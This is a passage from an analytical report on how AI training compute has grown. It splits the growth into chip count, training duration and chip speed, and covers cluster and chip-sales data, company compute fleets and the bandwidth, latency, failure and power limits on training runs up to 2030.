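| Chip count | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Product of the three rates | 3.65 | not given | 100% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | – |

At these rates, the number of chips in a run doubles every 16 months, the length of the run every 20 months and the speed of a chip every two years. Each factor's share of the growth is its central growth rate divided by the sum of all three rates. For chips, that is 0.228 / (0.228 + 0.185 + 0.149) = 0.41.

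The intervals for chip count and training time overlap, so chip count only probably contributed more. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an overview of its database, accordingly calls the growing quantity of hardware "likely" the most significant driver.

### Why the three factors fall short of the total

The three rates multiply to 3.65x a year, but compute grew 4.17x a year. Over six years the gap compounds to a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. A developer may publish a model's size and token count, which are enough to calculate the compute, without giving the number of chips. Another may name the chip but not say how long training took. Each rate therefore comes from a somewhat different group of models.

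Epoch AI multiplied the three figures together for each model that had all of them, then fitted a trend to the products. The trend was growth of 4.27x a year, with an 80% interval of 3.58x to 4.93x, which is not significantly different from the trend in compute. This check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI calculates some models' compute from their chips and training time, so for those models the two series can differ only because of utilisation.

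Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of a frontier run, counting only energy and the value the hardware loses during training, grew 2.4x a year from 2016. Dividing that by 1.2x, their figure for annual growth in training time, suggests that the purchase cost of the hardware behind each run doubled every year. A direct fit to 40 estimates of purchase cost gave 2.5x a year. They say the two growth rates differ because each analysis included different models.

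The growth in training costs offers a rough check on this split. Chip count grew 1.69x a year and training time grew 1.53x, so chip-hours grew about 2.6x. If the cost of a chip-hour stayed about the same, the cost of a run should have grown at a similar rate, and the estimate of 2.4x a year is close. This agreement is only modest support, because the periods differ by two years and both studies draw on the same database.

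The table omits utilisation because Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. Among these, it rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Including it would attribute 7% of the growth to utilisation and reduce the chips' share to 38%. It would also close most of the gap between 3.65x and 4.17x. But among the models with complete data, the other three factors together grow as fast as compute, which implies that utilisation did not rise. There are too few data to settle whether it rose, but the effect is small either way.

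### Other selections and an earlier start

Epoch AI found that the median share of the growth that came from more chips was 48% among the top 5 models and 40% among the top 10. The 40% is the median of the resampled shares, so it differs slightly from the 41% above. The growth rates for the top 5, 10 and 15 did not differ significantly.

Starting the period in 2017 mainly affects speed per chip, which then grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x. If the other two rates stayed the same, the share of growth from more chips would fall to 37% and the share from faster chips would rise to 33%. The V100, released in 2017, has special units for multiplying grids of numbers in 16-bit arithmetic, so a series that starts just before developers adopted it includes one more large jump in speed.

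Because of these jumps, a smooth growth rate for chip speed is somewhat artificial. Peak speed rose 7.9-fold in two steps from the V100 to the H100, equivalent to growth of 1.41x a year for six years. Epoch AI also fitted a stepped line, and its overall growth was not significantly different from that of the smooth line.

Part of the increase in speed comes from less precise arithmetic. The study uses each chip's peak speed in the number format the developer used, or in the most likely one if the developer did not report it, so the move from 32-bit to 16-bit training counted as faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites the speed of AI chips in general as growing 1.28x a year at 32-bit precision and 1.38x at 16-bit. In the leading clusters, speed per chip grew 1.6x a year, probably because their owners buy the newest chips. The number of chips in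 those clusters also grew 1.6x a year, close to the rate for training runs.

### Before 2018

No comparable split exists for earlier years, but according to the sources, using more chips was the main cause of the growth. OpenAI concluded in 2018 that specialised hardware had contributed, but that most of the growth came from researchers repeatedly finding ways to spread training over more chips and being willing to pay for them. Between the 2012–2014 runs it describes and the large runs of 2014–2016, the number of GPUs rose roughly tenfold, while the peak speed of each GPU rose about fivefold, from 1–2 to 5–10 teraFLOP/s.

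Longer runs contributed much less. Epoch AI lists training times of 5.5 days for AlexNet in 2012 and four days for BERT-Large in 2018. Across all notable models since 2010, training time grew only 1.2x a year.

Using more chips required larger batches as well as more money. Data parallelism splits each batch among the chips, so a small batch can't keep many of them busy. But beyond some batch size, the model learns little more from each batch, and the additional chips are largely wasted. According to OpenAI, this limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016. Researchers later managed to train with much larger batches. OpenAI mentions tens of thousands of examples for image classification and language modelling, and millions for the programs that played Dota 2. It considered these larger batches important in making the growth in compute possible.

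Another approach was to run many nearly independent jobs. In 2016 Google used 800 GPUs to search for good neural network designs. In its calculation for the project, OpenAI assumed that the search took 28 days and covered 12,800 small networks. Google trained and tested each network separately, so the chips hardly needed to exchange data, as with those that played AlphaZero's games.

This affects comparisons of chip counts over long periods. Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares those 800 GPUs with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which gives growth of about 1.5x a year. Starting instead from the 96 GPUs that trained Google's translation system GNMT, also in 2016, gives 1.9x a year. GNMT is the better match for Llama because all of its chips worked on the same network.

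### The split between individual runs

The same arithmetic works for any two runs with known chips and durations. Between Gopher, which DeepMind trained in late 2020, and Llama 3.1 405B, the number of chips rose 4-fold, peak speed per chip 8-fold, training time 2.1-fold and average utilisation 1.2-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 80-fold increase in compute. The table shows the breakdown for this pair, and for GPT-3 and Llama under two assumptions about GPT-3's unknown chip count.

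| Growth measured | More chips | Faster chips | Longer training | Higher utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher to Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 47% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-3 (10,000 chips, 15 days) to Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 43% | 35% | 12% |
| GPT-3 (2,000 chips, 74 days) to Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 43% | 1% | 12% |
| Fitted trend, top 10 since 2018 | 41% | 27% | 33% | left out |

Faster chips account for more of the growth in these pairs than in the fitted trend because the whole jump from V100-class chips to the H100 happened within about four years.

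The uncertainty about GPT-3's chip count has little effect on the fitted trend. Epoch AI lists a training time of 15 days for GPT-3, which follows from assuming 10,000 chips, so the fit probably used that count. If the fit used about 40 models spread evenly from 2018 to 2024, lowering GPT-3's count to 2,000 would raise the growth in chip counts only from 1.69x to about 1.71x a year.

### Training time since 2023

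Estimates of how fast training time has grown depend on the models and period studied. For the top 10 models since 2018, the estimate is 1.53x a year. For the top 5 language models since 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x, based on 38 models.

Recent runs suggest that this growth has stalled. Epoch AI's list of training times includes six models above 1e25 FLOP.

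| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 1.1e25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8e25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5e26 | 90 |

Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, compute rose 17-fold while training time hardly changed. Grok 3's H100s are a little over three times as fast as GPT-4's A100s, so at equal utilisation the number of chips must have risen more than fivefold. More chips would then account for about 60% of the growth in compute.

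This evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. xAI has not published a duration for Grok 3, and anyone who assumes about three months for every undisclosed run will find no growth in duration. Meta's reported GPU-hours also imply 78 days rather than 89 for Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips.

### Projecting chip counts from 2020

At 1.69x a year, the number of chips grows 13.8-fold in five years. The table applies this rate, and both ends of its 80% interval, to three possible baselines for 2020.

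| Chips in 2020 | 2025 at 1.50x a year | 2025 at 1.69x a year | 2025 at 1.91x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (GPT-3, if it used the whole supercomputer) | 76,000 | 138,000 | 254,000 |
| 4,096 (Gopher) | 31,000 | 56,000 | 104,000 |
| 1,000 (roughly one of Google's TPU pods) | 7,600 | 14,000 | 25,000 |

The highest projection is 33 times the lowest. The 2020 baseline contributes a factor of 10 to this range and the growth rate a factor of 3.3, so a better estimate of the baseline would narrow the range more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

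The baseline also determines which kind of run the projection describes. The growth rate comes from top-10 models in general, many of which used about 1,000 chips around 2020, so starting from 1,000 gives a rough figure for an ordinary top-10 run in 2025. Starting from 10,000 gives a figure for a run as exceptional as GPT-3 would have been if it had used the whole supercomputer.

Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison a year earlier. Four years of growth at 1.69x a year gives 82,000, 33,000 and 8,200 chips from the three baselines. Meta used up to 16,384, which is a fifth of the highest figure, half the middle one and twice the lowest. Another training run of the time may have used more chips. Rahman notes that Google trained Gemini Ultra on a larger number of TPUs but did not report how many.

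No developer has published the chip count for any of the largest training runs of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute implies 90,000 to 150,000 H100s if the run lasted 90 days at 30–50% utilisation. Pilz and colleagues put xAI's whole Colossus cluster at 200,000 chips in March 2025, which is consistent with that range. A run of about 140,000 chips in 2025 is therefore plausible, but Grok 3 doesn't confirm the projection. xAI disclosed neither the compute nor the duration, and outsiders may have estimated the compute from the size of the cluster.

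### Chip generations, missing runs and reinforcement learning

The chip-count trend counts a V100 and an H100 as one chip each, regardless of speed. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on a third fewer chips, but their total peak speed was about twice as high. The projected chip counts also leave out speed. If speed per chip also follows its trend from the V100, the 138,000 chips projected for 2025 would match about 97,000 H100s.

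Epoch AI's list of training times also has only three models from 2025, and of these only Grok 3 is near the frontier. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are missing. The fitted rates therefore mostly describe runs up to 2024, and they are based on models whose hardware the developer published or outsiders could estimate. If the companies with the most chips are the most secretive, chip counts may have grown faster than 1.69x a year.

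Reinforcement learning also makes the contribution of extra chips harder to measure. Epoch AI associates the faster progress in AI capabilities since 2024 with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The decomposition study excludes fine-tuned models, so it mainly measures pre-training, in which all the chips must exchange data constantly. In reinforcement learning, many chips generate attempts at tasks, and they can work in separate groups that communicate much less. This makes it easier to add chips, but they usually run at lower utilisation, so doubling their number may add less than twice the compute.

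The two stages can also use different numbers of chips. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days and then runs reinforcement learning on 50,000 chips for 30 days. The run's chip count could be 20,000, 50,000 or the time-weighted average of 30,000. Only the average gives the right number of chip-days when multiplied by 90 days. Using the peak of 50,000 would overstate the total by two-thirds.

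## What clusters and chip sales show

Developers can keep a training run secret, but the machines it runs on are much harder to hide. A large cluster needs buildings, permits and a lot of electricity, and the companies that sell AI chips publish their revenue. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power exists and how fast it is growing, even if developers disclose nothing about their models. These estimates measure total capacity, and a training run may use only part of it.

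### A census of clusters

Pilz and colleagues collected data on AI clusters that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering the period in 12-day steps, and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. They checked the resulting candidates, about 2,500 in all, by hand and added systems from other sources, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. A system qualified if it stood on a single campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the peak speed of the fastest such system at the time. They found 501 qualifying systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the top 10 when they opened.

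The dataset covers only 10–20% of the capacity that meets this definition, and coverage varies by company and chip type. It includes about 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. It includes at least a fifth of all H100s produced up to 2025 but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It contains a matching cluster for about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

The peak speed of the leading clusters grew 2.5x a year in 16-bit arithmetic, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed about equally, each growing 1.6x a year. The power the clusters needed grew 2.0x a year, and the cost of their hardware grew 1.9x. Both grew faster than the number of chips because each new generation of chips costs more and draws more power.

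Most of the power and cost figures are calculated from chip counts. For power, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and then by a smaller factor for cooling and electrical losses. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips rated at 700 watts each, so this gives:

200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 310 megawatts

They estimated that its hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. They expect such cost estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time.

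Although the average growth rates are smooth, the computing power of the fastest system has grown very unevenly. The table shows the fastest system in the dataset at several dates, with H100-equivalents based on 16-bit speed.

| Date | Fastest known system | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 28,000 | 3,500 | 13 MW | $200 million |
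| June 2021 | OceanLight (China) | 108,000 | 6,000 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 38,000 | 14,600 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta's H100 cluster | 25,000 | 24,600 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Between 2019 and 2024, the fastest system became seven times as fast while its chip count fell slightly, so all of that growth came from faster chips. Over the next nine months, its speed rose eightfold, entirely because of more chips. Across the whole period, faster chips and more chips contributed about equally.

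The growth rate here also depends on the starting date. Summit opened before 2019, so the fit excludes it. From Summit in January 2019 to Colossus in March 2025, the speed of the record holder grew only 1.9x a year. Pilz and colleagues think including systems from before 2019 would probably lower the growth rate for chip counts too, but they have too little data for those years.

Governments built the early record-holding clusters to do scientific research. Companies then overtook them, and the company share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The leading company clusters grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for the leading public ones. By March 2025, the largest known public system had 22% of the speed of Colossus. Companies publish less about their systems than governments do, so their faster-growing capacity is harder to track.

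### Why training compute grew faster than clusters

The training compute of the largest models grew about 4.2x a year from 2018 to 2024, while the leading clusters grew 2.5x a year. Over six years, that is growth of about 5,500-fold and 240-fold, a 22-fold gap. Most of this gap disappears when the two are compared on the same basis.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Leading clusters, all owners, 16-bit speed | 2.5 |
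| Leading company clusters, 16-bit speed | 2.7 |
| Leading company clusters, fastest available number format | 3.0 |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4 |
| Company clusters (fastest format) × length of runs | 4.2 |

Longer runs account for a factor of 7.5 over the six years (1.4 to the power 6). The remaining factor of 3 comes from measuring only company clusters, where nearly all the large runs take place, and from counting the higher speed of newer chips in 8-bit arithmetic.

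The last step is questionable, because a chip's 8-bit mode speeds up training only if the developer uses it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mainly in 16-bit arithmetic on chips that also had an 8-bit mode. If all the large runs had used 16-bit arithmetic, clusters and longer runs would explain growth of 2.7 × 1.4 = 3.8x a year. That would leave a gap of 1.1x a year, or a factor of about 1.9 over six years. Better utilisation could fill the gap, since the few available estimates suggest it rose by about 1.1x a year. Using several clusters for one run, as with GPT-4.5 and reportedly Google's Gemini 1.0, could also fill it. If the largest runs went from one cluster to two equal ones over six years, that would add 1.12x a year.

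Pilz and colleagues also estimated the peak speed of the machine each large run required, by dividing the run's training compute by its duration and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. This required speed grew 3.4x a year, compared with 3.0x for company clusters, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of it may come from assuming that utilisation stayed constant. If utilisation rose 1.1x a year, the required speed grew only 3.1x a year.

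Throughout the period, the largest company clusters were roughly ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A developer could therefore enlarge its runs for a while just by giving them a bigger share of an existing cluster. But the same method gives a ratio of about 3.5 for Llama 3.1 405B and one of Meta's H100 clusters.

### Satellite images and building permits

Epoch AI has since built a second dataset by looking for data centres directly. It estimates a site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then converts that capacity into computing power using the efficiency of the chips the owner has probably installed. The estimates are firmer for a few sites, including both of xAI's in Memphis, because the owner disclosed the chips. The table lists selected record holders and projections from June 2026, in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed.

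| Date | Largest known site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 |
| Sep 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
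| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| Jan 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The first entry is a Google site that the earlier census missed. Two months after Meta's cluster of about 25,000 H100s topped that census, the Google site had more than three times the cluster's capacity. The eightfold jump to Colossus was therefore partly due to gaps in the data.

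The record has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, but this estimate is based on only ten observations. Epoch AI expects its capacity figure for a record holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and the opening date to be within three months. When it varied the data at random to reflect such errors, the fitted growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The earlier rate of 2.5x falls within that range, so growth may not have sped up. The dataset covers about 26% of the world's computing power, and Epoch AI thinks it has probably missed at least one record holder.

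These sites also provide an early test of Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation. They started from Colossus, continued each trend, and projected that the leading cluster would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. That figure is heavily rounded, since growth of 2.5x a year gives about 630,000. Prometheus had passed both numbers by May 2026. For June 2030, the same method projects a leading cluster with 2 million chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s, that would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. They consider the power the hardest of these to obtain.

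A site's H100-equivalents can differ greatly from its chip count. According to Epoch AI, xAI planned 550,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for Colossus 2, which would count as 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. At that ratio, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents projected for July 2026 would be about 430,000 chips. New Carlisle has more chips than H100-equivalents, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips are slower than H100s. Treating H100-equivalents as chips overstates the growth in chip counts since 2024 at sites that use Nvidia's newer products.

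### What chip sales add

Sales figures cover the whole market, including chips in data centres that nobody has located. Nvidia doesn't consistently report how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch AI starts from the company's quarterly revenue, splits it among chip types using management's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices to infer the number of chips. For example, if Nvidia earned $10 billion in a quarter from a chip that sold for $25,000, it sold 400,000 chips. The total revenue is known, but an error in the assumed price or mix of chips changes the estimate.

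The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two chip generations.

Higher spending accounts for only part of the growth. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware for data centres grew 3.4x, from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, to $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024. It then grew 2.6x to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Buyers also got more computing power for each dollar as they moved to newer chips.

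The total stock of chips has grown faster than sales. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. In 2025 it roughly tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which means about 13 million were sold that year. The stock keeps growing faster than sales for some time after a surge like that of 2023 because it was so small beforehand. If sales continued to grow 2.5x a year, buyers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and the stock would grow 2.7x. Its growth would then settle towards 2.5x a year.

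Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

Chip sales limit the total computing power available to all developers, but that total is far more than any single run uses. At the start of 2025 the world's stock was about 7 million H100-equivalents, and all of Colossus was only 3% of it. Training runs could therefore grow faster than chip sales for several years by taking a larger share of the stock.

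### How companies divide their compute

A company's fleet, meaning all the chips it uses, is larger than a single cluster and smaller than the world's stock. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity corresponds to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Computing power grew 17-fold in two years while electrical capacity grew 9.5-fold, because the power needed per H100-equivalent fell from about 2 kilowatts to 1.1.

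Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Estimates for Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are less certain because both companies also use chips for other things. Around half of Meta's computing power went to its recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

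Even which chips belong to a developer's fleet is debatable. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developers share in the revenue but may not be able to move those chips to research. Counting them would make each developer's fleet roughly a quarter larger.

Final training runs use only part of a company's chips, which also run experiments and serve users. By Denain and Wu's figure of 9.6%, final runs accounted for about $480 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. OpenAI also needed chips to serve ChatGPT's users, so final runs made up an even smaller share of its total compute.

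Anthropic's IPO filing shows that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If two-thirds went to research and development, and final training runs took a tenth of that, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, those runs cost about $590 million, or 7% of total compute spending.

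In September 2026 Anthropic also published a breakdown of its research compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the same company, proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. In the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and research driven by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both are shares of research compute, so their shares of the whole fleet are lower. Neither figure isolates final training runs, and a single week would be a poor guide to those because a developer may devote many chips to a run for three months and then none until the next.

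Growth in a company's chip fleet is weak evidence that its training runs are growing. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, which a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform in three days.

### From a cluster to a run

A cluster's size limits how large a training run it can complete in a given time. The table shows this limit for a hypothetical 90-day run that uses the entire cluster, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, alongside what is known about actual runs.

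| Cluster or site | H100-equivalents | Most it could do in 90 days (FLOP) | Training compute of actual models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Meta's H100 clusters, 2024 | 24,576 | 7.6e25 | 3.8e25 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Colossus 1, late 2024 | 100,000 | 3.1e26 | about 3.5e26 (Grok 3, estimated) |
| New Carlisle, March 2026 | 690,000 | 2.1e27 | under 1e26 (most Claude models of 2026) |

Training Llama 3.1 405B took half the maximum computation. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a twentieth of the computation that New Carlisle alone could have done in three months, though Anthropic may have trained some of them elsewhere.

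The estimate for Grok 3 is slightly above the ceiling in the table, which is possible because xAI may have reached a higher utilisation, trained for longer or used some of the chips it was adding. Colossus reached 200,000 chips only in the month xAI released the model, so using that number for the whole run would double the ceiling. The calculation needs the cluster's size during training, which may be much smaller than the size reported in the news when the model comes out.

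A cluster's owner may also not be the company using it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A list of clusters by owner would count about 300,000 H100-equivalents under xAI that Anthropic now uses. Satellite images don't show whether the chips are pre-training a model, running reinforcement learning or answering customers' questions.

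When a developer trains a model across several sites, the ceiling on training compute has to be based on all its chips. OpenAI had 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which gives a ceiling of 1.2e27 FLOP for GPT-4.5 under the same assumptions, about six times the estimate of 2e26 FLOP.

Cluster data also make it unlikely, though not impossible, that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP by the time it released Grok 4 in July 2025, as has been suggested. If Grok 4 started from Grok 3's 3.5e26 FLOP, and xAI then used all 200,000 chips in Colossus for reinforcement learning from mid-February to early July at 20% utilisation, that would have added about 4.8e26 FLOP, for a total of roughly 8e26. Reaching 1e27 would have required higher utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic or more chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 is more consistent with the cluster's capacity.

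## Limits on a single run, and forecasts to 2030

A developer can't enlarge a training run indefinitely by adding chips, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and beyond some size they spend more time waiting than calculating. Epoch AI put this point at about 2e28 FLOP for a three-month run on 2024 hardware, 40 times its estimate for Grok 4. Limits on electricity, chip supply and money could stop growth at a similar scale. Projections for the largest run of mid-2030 range from about 6e28 to more than 1e30 FLOP, depending mainly on how long growth of 4–5x a year continues.

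### Dividing the work among chips

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, based on a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, describes four ways to split a run across chips, including data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. In data parallelism, copies of the model share a batch and must combine their corrections once per batch. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Developers split each batch into small pieces and feed them in sequence so that later chips don't sit idle while the first ones work.

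Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer across chips. The chips must combine results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only between chips with very fast links, such as those in one server. Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different experts and each token goes to the chips that hold its experts.

Large runs combine several of these methods. Each method requires more communication as it creates more parts, while the total number of chips is the number of parts from each method multiplied together. The developer of Falcon-180B trained 64 copies of the language model at once, divided each copy into 8 pipeline stages, and spread each stage over 8 chips, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

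Splitting the work more finely also makes each multiplication smaller. Multiplying two d-by-d grids of numbers takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes of memory, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the memory traffic only to a quarter. Once the pieces are small enough, the chip is idle most of the time while data moves to and from memory. Faster chips reach this point sooner. The H100 is much faster than the A100 at arithmetic, but its memory and links improved less, so by Epoch AI's calculation the largest run it can complete efficiently is smaller.

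The 2e28 FLOP limit is where these delays start to dominate. A developer could exceed it, but each additional chip would contribute less. If the largest run grows 4–5x a year from Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP, it will reach 2e28 between late 2027 and early 2028.

### Larger batches and the latency wall

Larger batches would give each chip more work between exchanges, but their benefit diminishes beyond a point called the critical batch size. Each update to the parameters is an average over the batch, and once that average is reliable, more examples hardly improve it or reduce the number of steps needed.

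The number of steps leads to a limit that no number of chips can overcome. Each step has to pass through every layer forwards and backwards, and each exchange between chips takes a minimum time, the latency. Epoch AI assumed two multiplications per layer in each direction and 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found most efficient for dense models. The largest model that can finish in time then has

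parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × latency)

With batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, a three-month run can train a model of at most roughly 400 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. That takes about 2e31 FLOP, a limit Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Training on fewer tokens per parameter would get around it, but the developer would get less capability for its compute.

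Both limits depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows with model size. For its main estimate, Epoch AI assumed that it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Another group's measurements, published days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, suggested faster growth. Under those measurements, utilisation starts to fall at 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28, which is 150 times higher. The 2e28 figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting that growth will stop in 2028. Epoch AI suspected that the leading developers had better, unpublished measurements.

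### Hardware failures

When all the chips work on the same step, one faulty chip can stop the whole run, so developers save the model at intervals and restart from the last saved copy. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and one on a million chips every three minutes.

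If every interruption stopped training for ten minutes, a run like Meta's would lose about 5% of its time and a run on 100,000 chips would lose a third. On a million chips, training would never resume after an interruption. Larger runs therefore need more reliable chips, faster recovery, or software that can continue without the failed machines. Epoch AI treats this as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, and the way OpenAI's engineers fixed faults during the GPT-4.5 run supports that view.

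### Power and training across several sites

An H100 can draw about 1,700 watts, including its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). At that rate, the 16,000 chips used to train Llama 3.1 needed 27 megawatts, and a run on a million H100s would need 1.7 gigawatts, more than most power stations produce. In the United States, recent power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, new plants were waiting about five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically take ten.

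A developer can avoid the limits of one site by training across several, each with its own power supply. Data parallelism suits this arrangement because the sites need to exchange corrections only once per batch. Epoch AI calculated the delay if an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connected the main American data centres. Each exchange would require two trips round the loop, taking 110 milliseconds in total. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough for about 6e31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

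The capacity of the connection matters more than its length. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending the corrections through a single high-end network switch of 2024 would take about five seconds per batch, which would limit a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. But companies can lay more fibre and install more switches, which costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimated that links available by 2030 would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

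### Why runs stop getting longer

Running the same chips for longer avoids most of these difficulties. But a developer who starts early is committed to older chips and methods, and may finish after a competitor who waited.

In a simple model, the release date is fixed, and each year that a developer delays the start of a run multiplies the useful work done per day by g. A run of L years then does work proportional to L × g^(−L), which is greatest when L = 1 / ln g.

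| What improves each year | g | Best length (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar (1.4x) | 1.4 | 36 |
| The same, and algorithms (3x) | 4.2 | 8 |
| The same, and the budget (2.5x) | 10.5 | 5 |
| The same, but with algorithms improving 6x | 21 | 4 |

The best length for a run gets shorter as the field moves faster. In practice, developers can add chips or change methods partway through, so a longer run is less of a handicap than in the model. Still, the model's result is close to the roughly three months that the largest runs with known or estimated durations have taken since 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* mentions a more detailed calculation that gave a maximum of six months in its most aggressive scenario.

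Epoch AI's own projection limited training runs to one year. Training compute for the top 5 language models had grown 4.8x a year since 2020. For the 19 models with known or estimated training durations, Epoch AI also calculated how much compute the same hardware could have supplied in a full year, which grew 3.2x a year. The two trends meet in early 2029, though the date is very uncertain. After that, runs would be at the one-year limit, and compute could grow only as fast as the hardware.

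The growth rates for the top 10 models since 2018 suggest a larger drop. Compute grew 4.17x a year and training time 1.53x, so without longer runs compute would have grown 4.17 / 1.53 = 2.7x a year. Over five years, that is a 150-fold increase instead of 1,260-fold.

Developers can avoid the drop by adding chips faster, as they seem to have done between GPT-4 and Grok 3. They can keep this up only while they get a growing share of the world's chips.

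### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

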